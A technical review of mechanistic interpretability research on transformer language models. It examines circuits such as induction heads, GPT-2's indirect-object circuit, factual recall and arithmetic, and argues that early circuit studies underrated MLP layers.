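Deleting a layer can show that a model needs it, but not what the layer does. To find that out, researchers trace one behaviour through a model and look for its circuit, the subset of components that produces it. The first circuits they found in language models consist almost entirely of attention heads. But the researchers had mostly excluded MLPs from the search, so these circuits don't show that MLPs matter little for the behaviours studied.

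### Toy models without MLPs

Elhage and colleagues worked out their methods on attention-only models with at most two layers. Without MLPs, one can write the model's output as a sum and study each term separately. Let $t_j$ be a vector that marks which token is at position $j$, $W_E$ the embedding matrix and $W_U$ the output matrix. Setting normalisation aside, a one-layer model gives the possible next tokens at position $i$ the scores

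$$W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E\, t_j$$

The first term depends only on the current token, so it can only reflect which tokens tend to follow that token. In each of the other terms, the product of four matrices is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The table lists how much head $h$ raises or lowers the score of each possible next token when the head attends to a given earlier token.

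An MLP can't be split up this way, because its activation function acts on the combination of everything that has reached a position. For example, the response of the "hot dog" neuron can't be separated into one table for "hot" and another for "dog".

Elhage and colleagues called the omission of MLPs "a major weakness" and wrote that they had been much less successful at understanding MLP layers. They justified the omission by arguing that ordinary transformers contain many circuits that run mainly through attention heads, and that these can be studied first.

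Their main discovery in the toy models was the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues asked in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) whether such heads explain most in-context learning, which they define as predicting tokens late in a text better than early ones. They studied 34 transformers and ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads.

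In small attention-only models, induction heads seemed to account for almost all in-context learning, and Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence for this as strong and causal. They rated their evidence as only medium for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in small models with MLPs. For large models, they had correlations and examples but no ablations.

The rating is lower because of the MLPs. In an attention-only model, in-context learning is essentially a sum of contributions from the heads. In a model with MLPs, some of it could come from MLPs processing the heads' outputs. Removing a head also disrupts that processing, so the resulting damage no longer measures only the head's own contribution.

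### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described the best-known circuit in an ordinary language model. They studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, completes sentences such as "After Mary and John went to the school, John gave a book to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. One way to get it is to find all the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that remains.

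Wang and colleagues measured the logit difference, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". "Mary" got the higher score in 99.3% of the sentences.

To find the heads responsible, they worked backwards from the output using path patching, which isolates the effect of one component on another. For example, to measure how a head affects the output directly, without the help of later heads, we run the model on the original sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names, and save every head's output. Then we run the original sentence again, replacing the chosen head's output with its output from the altered copy and holding every other head to its original output. If the logit difference drops a lot, the head's direct path to the output matters.

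The same method can measure how one head affects another's query, key or value. Here the third run only records what the second head would receive, and a fourth run inserts that recorded activation and recomputes everything after it.

Wang and colleagues found 26 heads, which they sorted into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Where they attend | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name Mover | 3 | From the last token to "Mary" | Copy the name to the output |
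| Negative Name Mover | 2 | From the last token to "Mary" | Lower the name's score |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | From the last token to the second "John" | Steer the Name Movers away from "John" |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction | 4 | From the second "John" to the token after the first | Give the same signal by another route |
| Previous Token | 2 | From the token after the first "John" to "John" | Supply what the Induction heads match |
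| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Mostly to one or both names | Take over if the Name Movers are missing |

The three Name Movers attend to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at various names just after the first MLP and applied each head's OV matrix and then the model's output matrix. The original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

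The S-Inhibition heads lower the score of "John" indirectly, by changing the queries of the Name Movers so that they attend less to "John". The output of the S-Inhibition heads contains both the name to avoid and its position. When Wang and colleagues patched in outputs with both inverted, the logit difference became −3.16, so the model preferred "John" nearly as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". Inverting only the position gave −0.99, and inverting only the name gave 1.77. The heads therefore rely more on the name's position than on the name itself.

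Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to work out how to confuse GPT-2 small. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice, the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" in 23% of cases. When the inserted sentence mentioned "John" instead, this happened in only 0.4% of cases.

To test whether the 26 heads are enough, they replaced the output of every other head with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by 0.46, leaving 87% of the original. This drop is the circuit's faithfulness score.

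The circuit did less well on completeness, which requires that removing heads affect the circuit and the whole model in the same way. A search for the worst cases found sets of heads whose removal had very different effects on the two, with a gap of up to 3.09. This is partly because the model has redundant heads. Removing all three Name Movers lowered the model's logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads took over.

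### What the MLPs did in the meantime

The 87% is the score of 26 heads together with all 12 MLP layers. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on MLPs in their main experiments, and during path patching they let the MLPs recompute their outputs. A "direct" effect of a head can therefore include whatever the MLPs did with its output. In the "hot dog" model, path patching from the head to the output would lower *food* from 2 to 0, and this would count as a direct effect of the head, although the MLP fills the *food* slot.

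They concentrated on attention heads because the task requires moving information between positions, which only attention layers can do. They acknowledged that MLPs might still transform the information at each position and tested this in an appendix by replacing the MLP layers' outputs with averages.

Knocking out a single MLP layer did little harm unless it was the first. Without the first MLP layer, the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary", reversing its original ranking. Knocking out all 11 later layers together also reversed the ranking, making "John" about three times as likely as "Mary" (a logit difference of −1.1).

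So the heads in the circuit cannot do the task without the MLPs. The averages come from sentences of the same form with other names, so replacing a layer with its average would have done no harm if the layer only supplied something constant, such as a signal that a name comes next. At least some of the later layers must therefore respond to the particular sentence in a way that affects the task. No single one of them is essential, so they probably overlap in what they do. The experiment does not show whether they compute something about the names or merely keep the vectors in a form that the heads can use, and Wang and colleagues left a closer study of the MLPs to future work.

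### The docstring circuit

A second circuit comes from a four-layer attention-only model trained on English text and Python code. Python functions often have a docstring, a comment that lists the function's arguments in order. If a function has the arguments *load*, *size*, *files* and *last*, and the docstring has already described *load* and *size*, the next line should describe *files*. The model predicts the right argument about 75% of the time.

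The model finds the answer by matching the word before it. In the first line of the function, two heads move information about *size* to the position of *files*. At the end of the prompt, an induction head attends to the continuation of the previous docstring line and retrieves *size*. Two heads in the last layer can then attend to *files*, the argument that follows *size* in the function's first line, and copy it to the output.

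On a harder version with extra arguments as distractions, the full model was right 56% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. With only eight heads left intact, it was right 42% of the time, and leaving three more intact raised this to 58%.

The model in this analysis has no MLPs, so the analysis could not have overlooked them. But the researchers who found the circuit picked the task because this model could do it and a similar three-layer model, also without MLPs, could not. They later tried three-layer models with MLPs, which did it easily. MLPs therefore seem to help even with a task that consists of finding a word and copying it. The comparison is informal, though, and a wider or longer-trained three-layer model without MLPs might have succeeded too.

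### Why researchers started with heads

One reason early circuit studies left out MLPs is that models have far more MLP neurons than attention heads. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 36,864 MLP neurons. An experimenter can ablate every head in 144 runs and every pair of heads in about 10,000, but there are about 680 million pairs of neurons. In their appendix, Wang and colleagues treated each MLP layer as a single unit, which can show only whether a whole layer of 3,072 neurons matters.

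Heads are also easier to interpret than MLP neurons. An attention pattern shows which words a head reads from, and this often suggests a hypothesis immediately. A neuron's activation is a single number. The neuron may also respond to several unrelated kinds of text, which makes results like those of Geva and colleagues hard to summarise. Transcoders and other methods that split MLP layers into more readable parts came later.

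The choice of tasks added to the bias. Researchers wanted behaviours with a simple algorithm and a one-word answer, and copying a word from earlier in the text fits that well. Other simple tasks give a different picture. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, describe two as dominated by MLPs. One is choosing "he" or "she" for a person named earlier, and the other is choosing "are" rather than "is" after "The keys on the cabinet". (Attention still has to bring the information that "keys" is plural.)

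Even so, when Tigges and colleagues tracked how individual components develop during training, they tracked only attention heads. One of their tasks, completing a range of years with a later year, also involves MLPs, but they left the MLPs out because researchers know little about what such MLPs do in general.

### The first MLP as part of the embedding

The first MLP (MLP0, counting from zero) is the only MLP whose removal alone ruined the indirect-object task. A common explanation is that it acts as an extension of the embedding. The model looks up a vector for each token, the first MLP turns it into a more useful vector, and later layers use the result. Lad and colleagues suggested much the same about the whole first block. Wang and colleagues' copying test fits this view, because they took the names' vectors from after the first MLP, as if those were the real embeddings.

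In the docstring model, an attention head in the first layer does something similar. It affects the logit difference by up to 1.1, but forcing it to attend only to the current token lowers the logit difference by less than 0.1. Nearly all its effect therefore comes from applying its OV matrix to the token it is already at. The model has no MLP to adjust the embeddings, so it uses this head instead, and the head moves very little information between positions.

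The ablations show that later layers need the first MLP, but they don't show that this MLP uses only the current token. In Pythia models, the current token is its only input. In GPT-2 small, the first attention layer runs before it and contains two of the three Duplicate Token heads, so at the second "John" the first MLP may already receive the information that the name is a repeat. Ablating the MLP could therefore damage that information as well as information about the names themselves.

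### Components that erase earlier outputs

Another problem with head-centred analysis is that later components may delete a component's output. Elhage and colleagues noticed attention heads that seem to delete information from the residual stream, and MLP neurons that may do the same because their output weights point in nearly the opposite direction to their input weights.

Researchers have since confirmed this kind of clean-up in a four-layer model with MLPs. One head in the first layer writes a vector that stays in the residual stream through the second layer. In the third layer, six heads together write about −0.9 times that vector, which removes most of it. When the researchers kept the first head's output out of the values of the third layer's heads, most of the erasing stopped, so those heads were responding to that output.

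Clean-up distorts the results of direct logit attribution, a popular shortcut that multiplies a head's output by the model's output matrix to see which tokens the head favours. After "I went to university at Michigan", the first-layer head appears to favour "State" over "University". But its apparent contribution stays the same when the head receives unrelated text, and most of its output is gone by the end of the model. The six erasing heads, by contrast, appear to favour "University" over "State".

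The problem is worst for early heads. GPT-2 small's Name Movers are in the tenth and eleventh of its twelve layers, so little comes after them that could erase their output, though the Negative Name Movers may erase some of it. When Wang and colleagues removed the Name Movers, the negative heads lowered the score of "Mary" less, which is expected if they partly cancel what the Name Movers write. That would also explain some of the model's robustness to the removal.

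### Do heads carry the copying tasks?

The defence of the early studies is that heads do perform these tasks, so researchers who looked mainly at heads found the right components. Tigges and colleagues provide good evidence for this. They looked for the indirect-object circuit in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters and found largely the same types of head, connected in the same way. Individual heads lost their roles during training and others took over, but the algorithm stayed the same. Each step of the circuit generally accounted for more than half of the effect it could have had. But they calculated these shares by comparing some heads with all earlier heads, so the comparison again left out the MLPs.

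Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, returned to GPT-2 small with a method that covers both types of layer. They split every attention and MLP matrix into independent directions and trained a mask to keep as few as possible without changing the model's predictions. About 9% of the directions were enough to keep 70% accuracy on the indirect-object task, against 79% for the full model. (These figures are lower than Wang and colleagues' 99.3%, probably because it is not enough here for the right name to beat the other one.)

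The known heads stood out in the masks, which is reassuring because the method could have favoured other components. But the heads were more complex than their names suggest. In one Name Mover, one direction separates people from actions, another marks names as important, and a third picks out the first token of the text. Ahmad and colleagues again analyse an attention head in the most detail, and the role of the MLPs remains unexplained.

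*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2026) trained tiny models only on a symbolic version of the task. A one-layer model with two attention heads, no MLP and no normalisation reached perfect accuracy, so the task does not inherently need MLPs. GPT-2 small, which learned from ordinary text, evidently does use them.

Later descriptions tend to omit the MLPs. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) summarises the circuit as heads that get the right answer and heads that suppress the wrong one. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an account by GPT-5, which calls the circuit "largely attention-driven" and wrongly attributes its discovery to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research. "Attention-driven" is a fair description of the parts that Wang and colleagues identified, but as an account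 of how GPT-2 small does the task, it leaves out 11 MLP layers without which the model gets the answer backwards.

The circuit also poses a problem for the functional claim. If attention only moved information, the heads would deliver the names and another component would detect which one occurs twice. In GPT-2 small, the Duplicate Token heads appear to do this themselves, by attending from a name to its earlier occurrence. Wang and colleagues noted that they had not checked the weights to see how these heads detect a match.

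## Tasks in which attention fetches and MLPs compute

The answer to the indirect-object task is already in the prompt, so a model can get it by copying. When a model recalls a fact or adds two numbers, the answer usually isn't in the prompt, so some part of the model has to produce it. Researchers have measured attention and MLP layers side by side on these two tasks, and the results are the best evidence for the common account, although factual recall fits it less well than arithmetic.

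### Tracing a fact through GPT-2 XL

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) investigates where a model recalls a fact such as the location of the Space Needle. Its method, causal tracing, compares three runs. In the first, the model receives "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", and the experimenter saves all its internal vectors. In the second, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which usually spoils the prediction. The third run keeps the noise but restores one internal vector to its value from the first run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that vector carried information the answer depends on.

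*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a similar prompt, in which the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject's name, in layer 15, brought back 8.7 points. When they restored only MLP outputs at that token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

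They then restored a vector while keeping the later MLP outputs at that token fixed at their values from the noisy run. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers now had little effect, but restoring one higher up worked almost as well as before. Fixing the attention outputs instead did not cause this drop in the lowest layers. The answer therefore seems to depend on how the middle MLPs transform what is already at the name's last token.

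Meng and colleagues proposed that when a model recalls a fact, the middle MLPs take in a name and output the information the model has stored about it, and attention in higher layers copies that information to the end of the prompt. This fits the common account that attention moves information and MLPs compute.

### Attention heads that extract the answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at the second half of this proposal in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J (6 billion parameters) on about 1,200 prompts each, using only facts that the model got right. For example, the model completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple".

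They blocked attention from the last position to chosen earlier positions by setting the scores to minus infinity, which makes the weights zero. Information can get around a block in a single layer, so they blocked several neighbouring layers at once. Blocking attention to the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation ("is owned by"), in earlier layers cut it by 35% to 45%. The model apparently moves the relation to the last position first and the information about the subject later.

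From these and other experiments, Geva and colleagues concluded that recall has three steps. First, MLPs add information about the subject to the vector at its last token. When they multiplied that vector by the output matrix, the top tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "armor". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Zeroing ten early MLP layers at that position lowered this share by about 88%, while zeroing ten attention layers lowered it by less than 30%.

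Second, attention carries the relation to the last position. Third, attention heads there extract the right attribute from the enriched subject. To test this, the researchers checked which token each layer's output at the last position favoured most. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer favoured the model's eventual answer for 68.2% of prompts, while at least one MLP layer did so for 31.3%.

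The third step doesn't fit the functional claim. In the cases where an attention layer favoured the answer, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, and the attention layer moved it to first place. If attention only moved information, it would deliver the enriched vector unchanged, and a later MLP would pick out "Apple".

Some heads also seem to store facts. For 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose OV matrix alone, applied to one of the subject's tokens, ranks the answer among its top ten outputs. In GPT-2 XL, 150 heads held such token-answer pairs, and some held hundreds each. This resembles Nichani and colleagues' attention-only construction, in which the OV circuits store the facts. The test is approximate, though, because it applies the matrices to plain token embeddings rather than to the enriched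 vectors that the heads read.

Such a head computes nothing under the strict definition of computation once its attention pattern is fixed, because its OV matrix is linear. But it does more than move information, because it selects one attribute from many.

### Partial answers that add up

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found that extraction is often less selective than this suggests. They studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" in Pythia-2.8B, and split each head's direct effect on the output by the positions it read from.

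Subject heads read mainly from "Colosseum" and raise the scores of things associated with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Relation heads read mainly from "country of" and raise the scores of many countries, whatever the subject. Mixed heads do both. The MLPs at the last position also raise the scores of many countries, without raising the correct one more than the others. "Italy" scores highest because both the subject and the relation raise its score.

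The subject heads raise the scores of their attributes even when those attributes are irrelevant to the prompt. For "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them raises the score of "basketball". Chughtai and colleagues suggest that such errors do little harm as long as the contributions to the right answer add up to a clearly higher score than any other answer gets.

This is almost the reverse of the common account, at least at the end of the prompt. Attention heads supply the part of the answer that depends on the subject, while the direct contribution of the MLPs hardly depends on the subject. Neither type of layer has to combine subject and relation there, because the residual stream adds their separate contributions.

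But the study analyzed MLPs only at the last position, so it isn't evidence against their role in enriching the subject earlier. The dataset was small and handwritten, and the study counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten tokens. Preliminary results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

### Facts in newer models

The studies above used models released between 2019 and 2023. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) finds differences between model families. In the Qwen and DeepSeek models it examines, early attention layers contribute more than MLPs at the subject's last token, the opposite of what Meng and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL. The paper argues that Meng and colleagues' method of holding layers to their noisy outputs doesn't suppress attention enough, and confirms its own finding by blocking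 each module's output directly.

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* takes this as evidence that the early attention layers help store facts. A simpler possibility is that they only gather the name, which often has several tokens, by bringing the earlier tokens to the last. If the last token is only the "le" of "Needle", blocking early attention may leave the MLPs without a name to look up. Under either explanation, the dominance of MLPs at this position is not a general property of transformers.

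### Does editing show where a fact is stored?

Meng and colleagues supported their account by changing facts in the model. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), alters the second matrix of one MLP layer. Let $k$ be the layer's neuron activations at the last token of "Space Needle", and let $v$ be an output that would make the model answer "Paris". ROME replaces the matrix $W$ with

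$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k$ gives exactly $v$. The matrix $C$ describes the neuron activations on ordinary text, and including it changes the layer's other outputs as little as possible. On a standard test of 10,000 statements, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 99.8% of the time after the edit.

Hase and colleagues raised the main objection to this argument. If an edit works because it overwrites a stored fact, it should work best in the layer where the fact is stored. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each of them in several MLP layers. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this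 to only 94.8%. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the fact was originally stored in that layer.

Tracing may have explained little partly because there was little variation left to explain. ROME's average success was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so nearly all the variation comes from the difference between the last layer and the others. This can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues report similar results for other editing methods and measures of success.

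Meng and colleagues had also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact. If so, an edit could work well in a layer that doesn't hold the original fact. The three-step account makes this more plausible, since several MLP layers add to the subject's vector before heads read from it, and an edit to any of them could add a new attribute. Chughtai and colleagues mention a related suggestion, that ROME may insert a "loud" fact instead of replacing the old one.

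Hase and colleagues still consider causal tracing a reasonable way to locate information, but they object to using it to choose where to edit. They traced and edited only MLP layers, so their results don't show that attention stores the facts instead. The experiments that restore or block parts of the model are still evidence for the role of MLPs, but the success of ROME adds little to that evidence.

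### One prompt of the greater-than task

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) provides the clearest example of the division of labour in a small model. They prompted GPT-2 small with sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible next token is any number above 32. Over 10,000 sentences, the model assigned years after the start year a total probability that was on average 81.7 percentage points higher than the total for the other years.

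The model reads "1732" as two tokens, "17" and "32", and has to predict what follows the final "17". Hanna and colleagues used path patching to find the components responsible, with copies of the sentences in which the start year ends in "01". With this patched input, a component that normally raises the probability of years after 32 instead raises the probability of years after 01, and the model makes more mistakes.

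The circuit begins with seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9, counting from zero. At the final "17", these heads attend to "32". Multiplying their outputs by the model's output matrix shows that they favour the token "32". On their own, they would push the model towards predicting that the war ended in 1732, the year it began.

The last four MLPs, in layers 8 to 11, then turn "32" into a preference for later years. MLP 8 works mostly through the MLPs after it. Patching its direct path to the output lowers performance by 14%, but patching its paths through later MLPs lowers it by 39%. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the scores of years above 32. MLP 10 does this mainly through its direct path, and patching that path lowers performance by 56%. MLP 11 favours roughly the first 50 years after the start (about 33 to 82), which fits with few wars lasting longer.

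This comparison takes several neurons, because each neuron always writes the same vector and only the strength changes. Together, they can move the cutoff. Suppose one neuron fires when the start year is at least 30 and lowers the scores of all years up to 30, and another does the same for 60. Only the first fires if the start year is 32, but both fire if it is 65, which moves the cutoff to 60. The real neurons are less tidy, but the ten most important of the 3,072 in MLP 10 together produce a rough version of greater-than.

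Hanna and colleagues tested the circuit by giving it the original sentences while the rest of the model received the "01" versions. The difference in probability was 72.7 points, or 89.5% of the unmodified model's. When they gave the circuit the "01" versions and the rest of the model the original sentences, the difference fell to −36.6 points, so the model preferred years that were too early.

The account of what the heads pass on is less complete. When Hanna and colleagues removed all linearly readable information about the start year from the heads' outputs, the difference fell only from 81.7 to 64.7 points. Their patches also can't show how much computation goes into finding the year. The original and altered sentences have the year in the same place, so the heads probably attend to the same position in both.

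In 2025, the interpretability company Goodfire repeated the analysis with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to the MLP outputs of their own layer and all later layers. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes features that favour large numbers, some of which also respond to prices and percentages. But several depend less on the start year than Hanna and colleagues' neurons do. One raises the score of 62 even if the war began in year 90 of the century. Another is active only for start years from 6 to 14 and favours years from about 10 to 30.

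These differences may arise partly because Goodfire chose the features using a single prompt, with the start year 1711. The replication also doesn't independently test the division of labour between attention and MLPs, because transcoders describe only MLPs. If attention did some of the comparison, none of these features would represent it.

### Moving operands and computing results

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, found a way to tell whether a component carries the numbers in an ordinary arithmetic question or the result. They patched activations between questions such as "How much is 11 plus 7?" in GPT-J and three other models. The components with large effects were the first MLP at the numbers and, at the last token, attention in the middle layers and MLPs in the middle and late layers.

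They then used pairs of questions with the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Patching a component that carries the numbers should still disrupt the answer, but patching one that carries only the result should make no difference. In GPT-J, MLPs in the second half of the model accounted for 40.2% of the total effect of all MLPs when the results differed, but only 4.4% when they were the same. The attention layers with the largest effects were the same in both cases. This supports the idea that attention brings the numbers to the last token and the MLPs there compute the result, a distinction that ordinary patching can't make.

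Stolfo and colleagues made two further comparisons to check whether the late MLPs handle every kind of answer. These MLPs accounted for 8.7% of the effect of all MLPs when the model had to retrieve a number from the prompt, and 4.2% when it had to produce a fact. The researchers treated each attention layer as a whole, which could hide individual heads that do something different.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined both heads and neurons, mainly in Llama 3 8B. For prompts such as "226 − 68 =", only a few heads matter, and each copies information from one position to the final position. The MLPs do the remaining computation. Together, these heads and the MLPs form a circuit that reproduces 96% of the model's performance on average across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

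Linear classifiers trained to read the result from the residual stream succeeded only at the last position and only from layer 16 onwards, halfway up the model, where the circuit contains no attention heads. This comes close to the definition of computation as making something linearly readable that wasn't before, and it places that computation in the MLPs.

The MLPs seem to combine many simple rules rather than follow anything like the method children learn at school. About 200 neurons per layer are enough, and most of them respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180. It raises the scores of numbers in that range, including 158, the right answer, but raises the scores of 158's neighbours just as much. Other neurons raise the scores of other sets of numbers, and 158 gets the highest score if it belongs to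 enough of these sets. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". An automated method assigned 91% of the most important neurons for each operation to at least one such heuristic.

### Arithmetic in several steps

The division is harder to see when a calculation has several steps. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a 12-layer GPT-2 on problems such as "a=1+4, d=5-a, c=1+d", where it must give the value of *c* without writing out the steps. All results are remainders after division by 23. The model had seen at most five steps in training, but it solved 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems.

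Patching showed that the model computes each intermediate result at the end of its step and uses it in the next. When Lin and colleagues restricted attention to the current step, accuracy fell sharply, but it recovered quickly when attention could also reach the previous step. Attention had the largest effects in the middle layers, while MLPs mattered most in the first and last ones. Lin and colleagues suggest that MLPs first strengthen the features of the numbers and operators, attention then passes intermediate results along, and the final MLPs strengthen the right answer. This account doesn't identify which layers do the additions in between.

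In *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to solve networks of equations by applying the same layers repeatedly, with arithmetic done on remainders after division by 23. One attention layer finds the names of the variables that an equation needs, a second uses the names to fetch their values, and an MLP adds the values. However, they supervised the model's internal states during training so that it solved the equations in order. A model trained only on final answers might divide the work differently.

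## Attention heads that transform what they copy

In the arithmetic circuits, attention heads delivered the numbers unchanged and MLPs produced the result. Other heads change what they read, with OV circuits that turn a number into the next number or, apparently, a word into its opposite. These heads look like direct counterexamples to the functional claim, but a standard reply is that a fixed matrix only translates.

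### Successor heads

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, describe heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", "first" into "second" and "1" into "2". To find them, they computed what they call the effective OV circuit of every head:

$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

Here $W_{OV}$ is the product $W_O W_V$. The result is the same kind of table that Elhage and colleagues used for models without MLPs, except that each token's embedding passes through the first MLP before it reaches the head.

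Gould and colleagues tested the heads on eight series, including numbers up to 200, days, months and letters. A head passes the test on "Monday" if it gives "Tuesday" a higher score than any other day. A successor head is one that passes on more than half of all the tokens. They found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. GPT-2 Large has none, and the heads are rare in the models that do have them. In Pythia 1.4B, the best head scores eight times as high as the second best.

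The definition of a successor head leaves out the attention pattern. If a text ends in "Monday", the head can attend from that token to itself. It then moves nothing between positions and only applies its matrix.

### How one matrix can add one

The head in Pythia 1.4B works on features from the first MLP. Gould and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on that MLP's outputs and, for each number, identified the feature that mattered most to the head. Numbers with the same last digit tended to share the same feature. Passing the feature for a last digit of 2 through the head's matrix and then the output matrix gives high scores to numbers ending in 3.

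These features partly extend to other series. A linear classifier that learned to read the last digit from number tokens also gave the right position for 94 of 102 other tokens, such as "February" and "twelve". Subtracting the feature for 5 from the vector for "fifth" and adding the feature for 7 makes the head favour "eighth".

When the new digit was larger than the old one, this worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% for months. It worked much worse when the new digit was smaller, because the head is generally biased toward larger numbers and the features do not reproduce that bias. It failed for days and letters. The last-digit features are therefore only part of the mechanism.

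A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Gould and colleagues learned a linear map that splits each vector into a position (such as "second") and a series (such as "month"), then combined the position of one token with the series of another. The combined vector always decoded to the right token on held-out pairs. In informal tests, "triangle" had position 3 and "week" had position 7. But when they passed the combined vectors through the successor head, it gave the right next item for only 90% of the held-out pairs, and for 12.5% when the position came from a Roman numeral. The head evidently uses information that the split does not capture.

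### Do models rely on successor heads?

A head that can add one in principle may contribute little when the model runs. To test this, Gould and colleagues took 128 excerpts from a large text collection and replaced the head's direct contribution to the output with its average. They found that 38% of the head's total benefit came from cases where the right next token was the successor of a token the head attended to. On 64 prompts that continue a numbered list, removing the head's contribution lowered the right answer's score more than removing any other head's did. This comparison covered only heads, so an MLP could still matter more.

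One attention head in GPT-2 small apparently transforms what it copies. Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, identified head 9.1 (head 1 of layer 9, counting from zero) as a likely successor head, one that turns a number into the next number. They passed the numbers from 1 to 97 through its OV circuit, starting from the residual stream after the first MLP, and counted a success if the next number was among the top five tokens. Head 9.1 scored 87.37%, while the average head scored 3.29%. The test is lenient, since the original number was also in the top five 59% of the time.

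Removing head 9.1 from the circuit lowered performance on number sequences by 35%, while removing the MLP in the same layer lowered it by more than 90%. When Lan and colleagues applied the output matrix to the residual stream after each layer, the next item usually became the top prediction only after this MLP. They conclude that the MLP is mainly responsible, and that the head may just strengthen the answer or act as a backup. However, the MLP could instead be amplifying what the head has just written, and neither measurement rules this out.

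Given "February", head 9.1 favours "third" instead of "March", yet removing the head harms month sequences even more than number sequences (43%). Perhaps the head supplies the rank and a later component turns it into a month.

In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) looked for successor heads in three models with about a billion active parameters each, using prompts such as a sequence of five consecutive months. A successor head should attend to the last item, which is also the current token, so Xu removed the five heads in each model that best fitted this pattern. The table compares the resulting change in accuracy, in percentage points, with the average change from removing five random heads in the same layers.

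| Model | Accuracy of the intact model | Change without the five candidates | Change without five random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 78.8% | −38.1 | −21.0 |
| OLMo 1B | 80.5% | −80.5 | −57.5 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 76.3% | −1.7 | −21.3 |

The attention pattern differs by model. The top candidates in OLMo and OLMoE give the current token at least 78% of their attention, as expected. Pythia's top candidate gives the current token 7% and the previous token 91%. In OLMoE, removing the heads that attend to the previous token lowered performance by 57.6 points, far more than removing the supposed successor heads did.

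These results are a reason not to identify heads by where they attend, but they provide little evidence about how common successor heads are. Xu did not examine the OV circuits. All five candidates in OLMo are in the first layer, where attention runs before the first MLP, so they cannot be applying a matrix to that MLP's output. The comparison with random heads is also weak for such early layers, because removing almost any five heads there does serious damage.

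### Opposite heads

Kamath and colleagues found heads in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that seem to turn a word into its opposite. The prompt was *Le contraire de "petit" est "* (the opposite of "small" is), which the model completes with "grand". An earlier analysis had shown that features for "small" activate features for "large" on this prompt, but not how. Kamath and colleagues worked out how much each head contributes to this effect and traced it to a limited set of heads.

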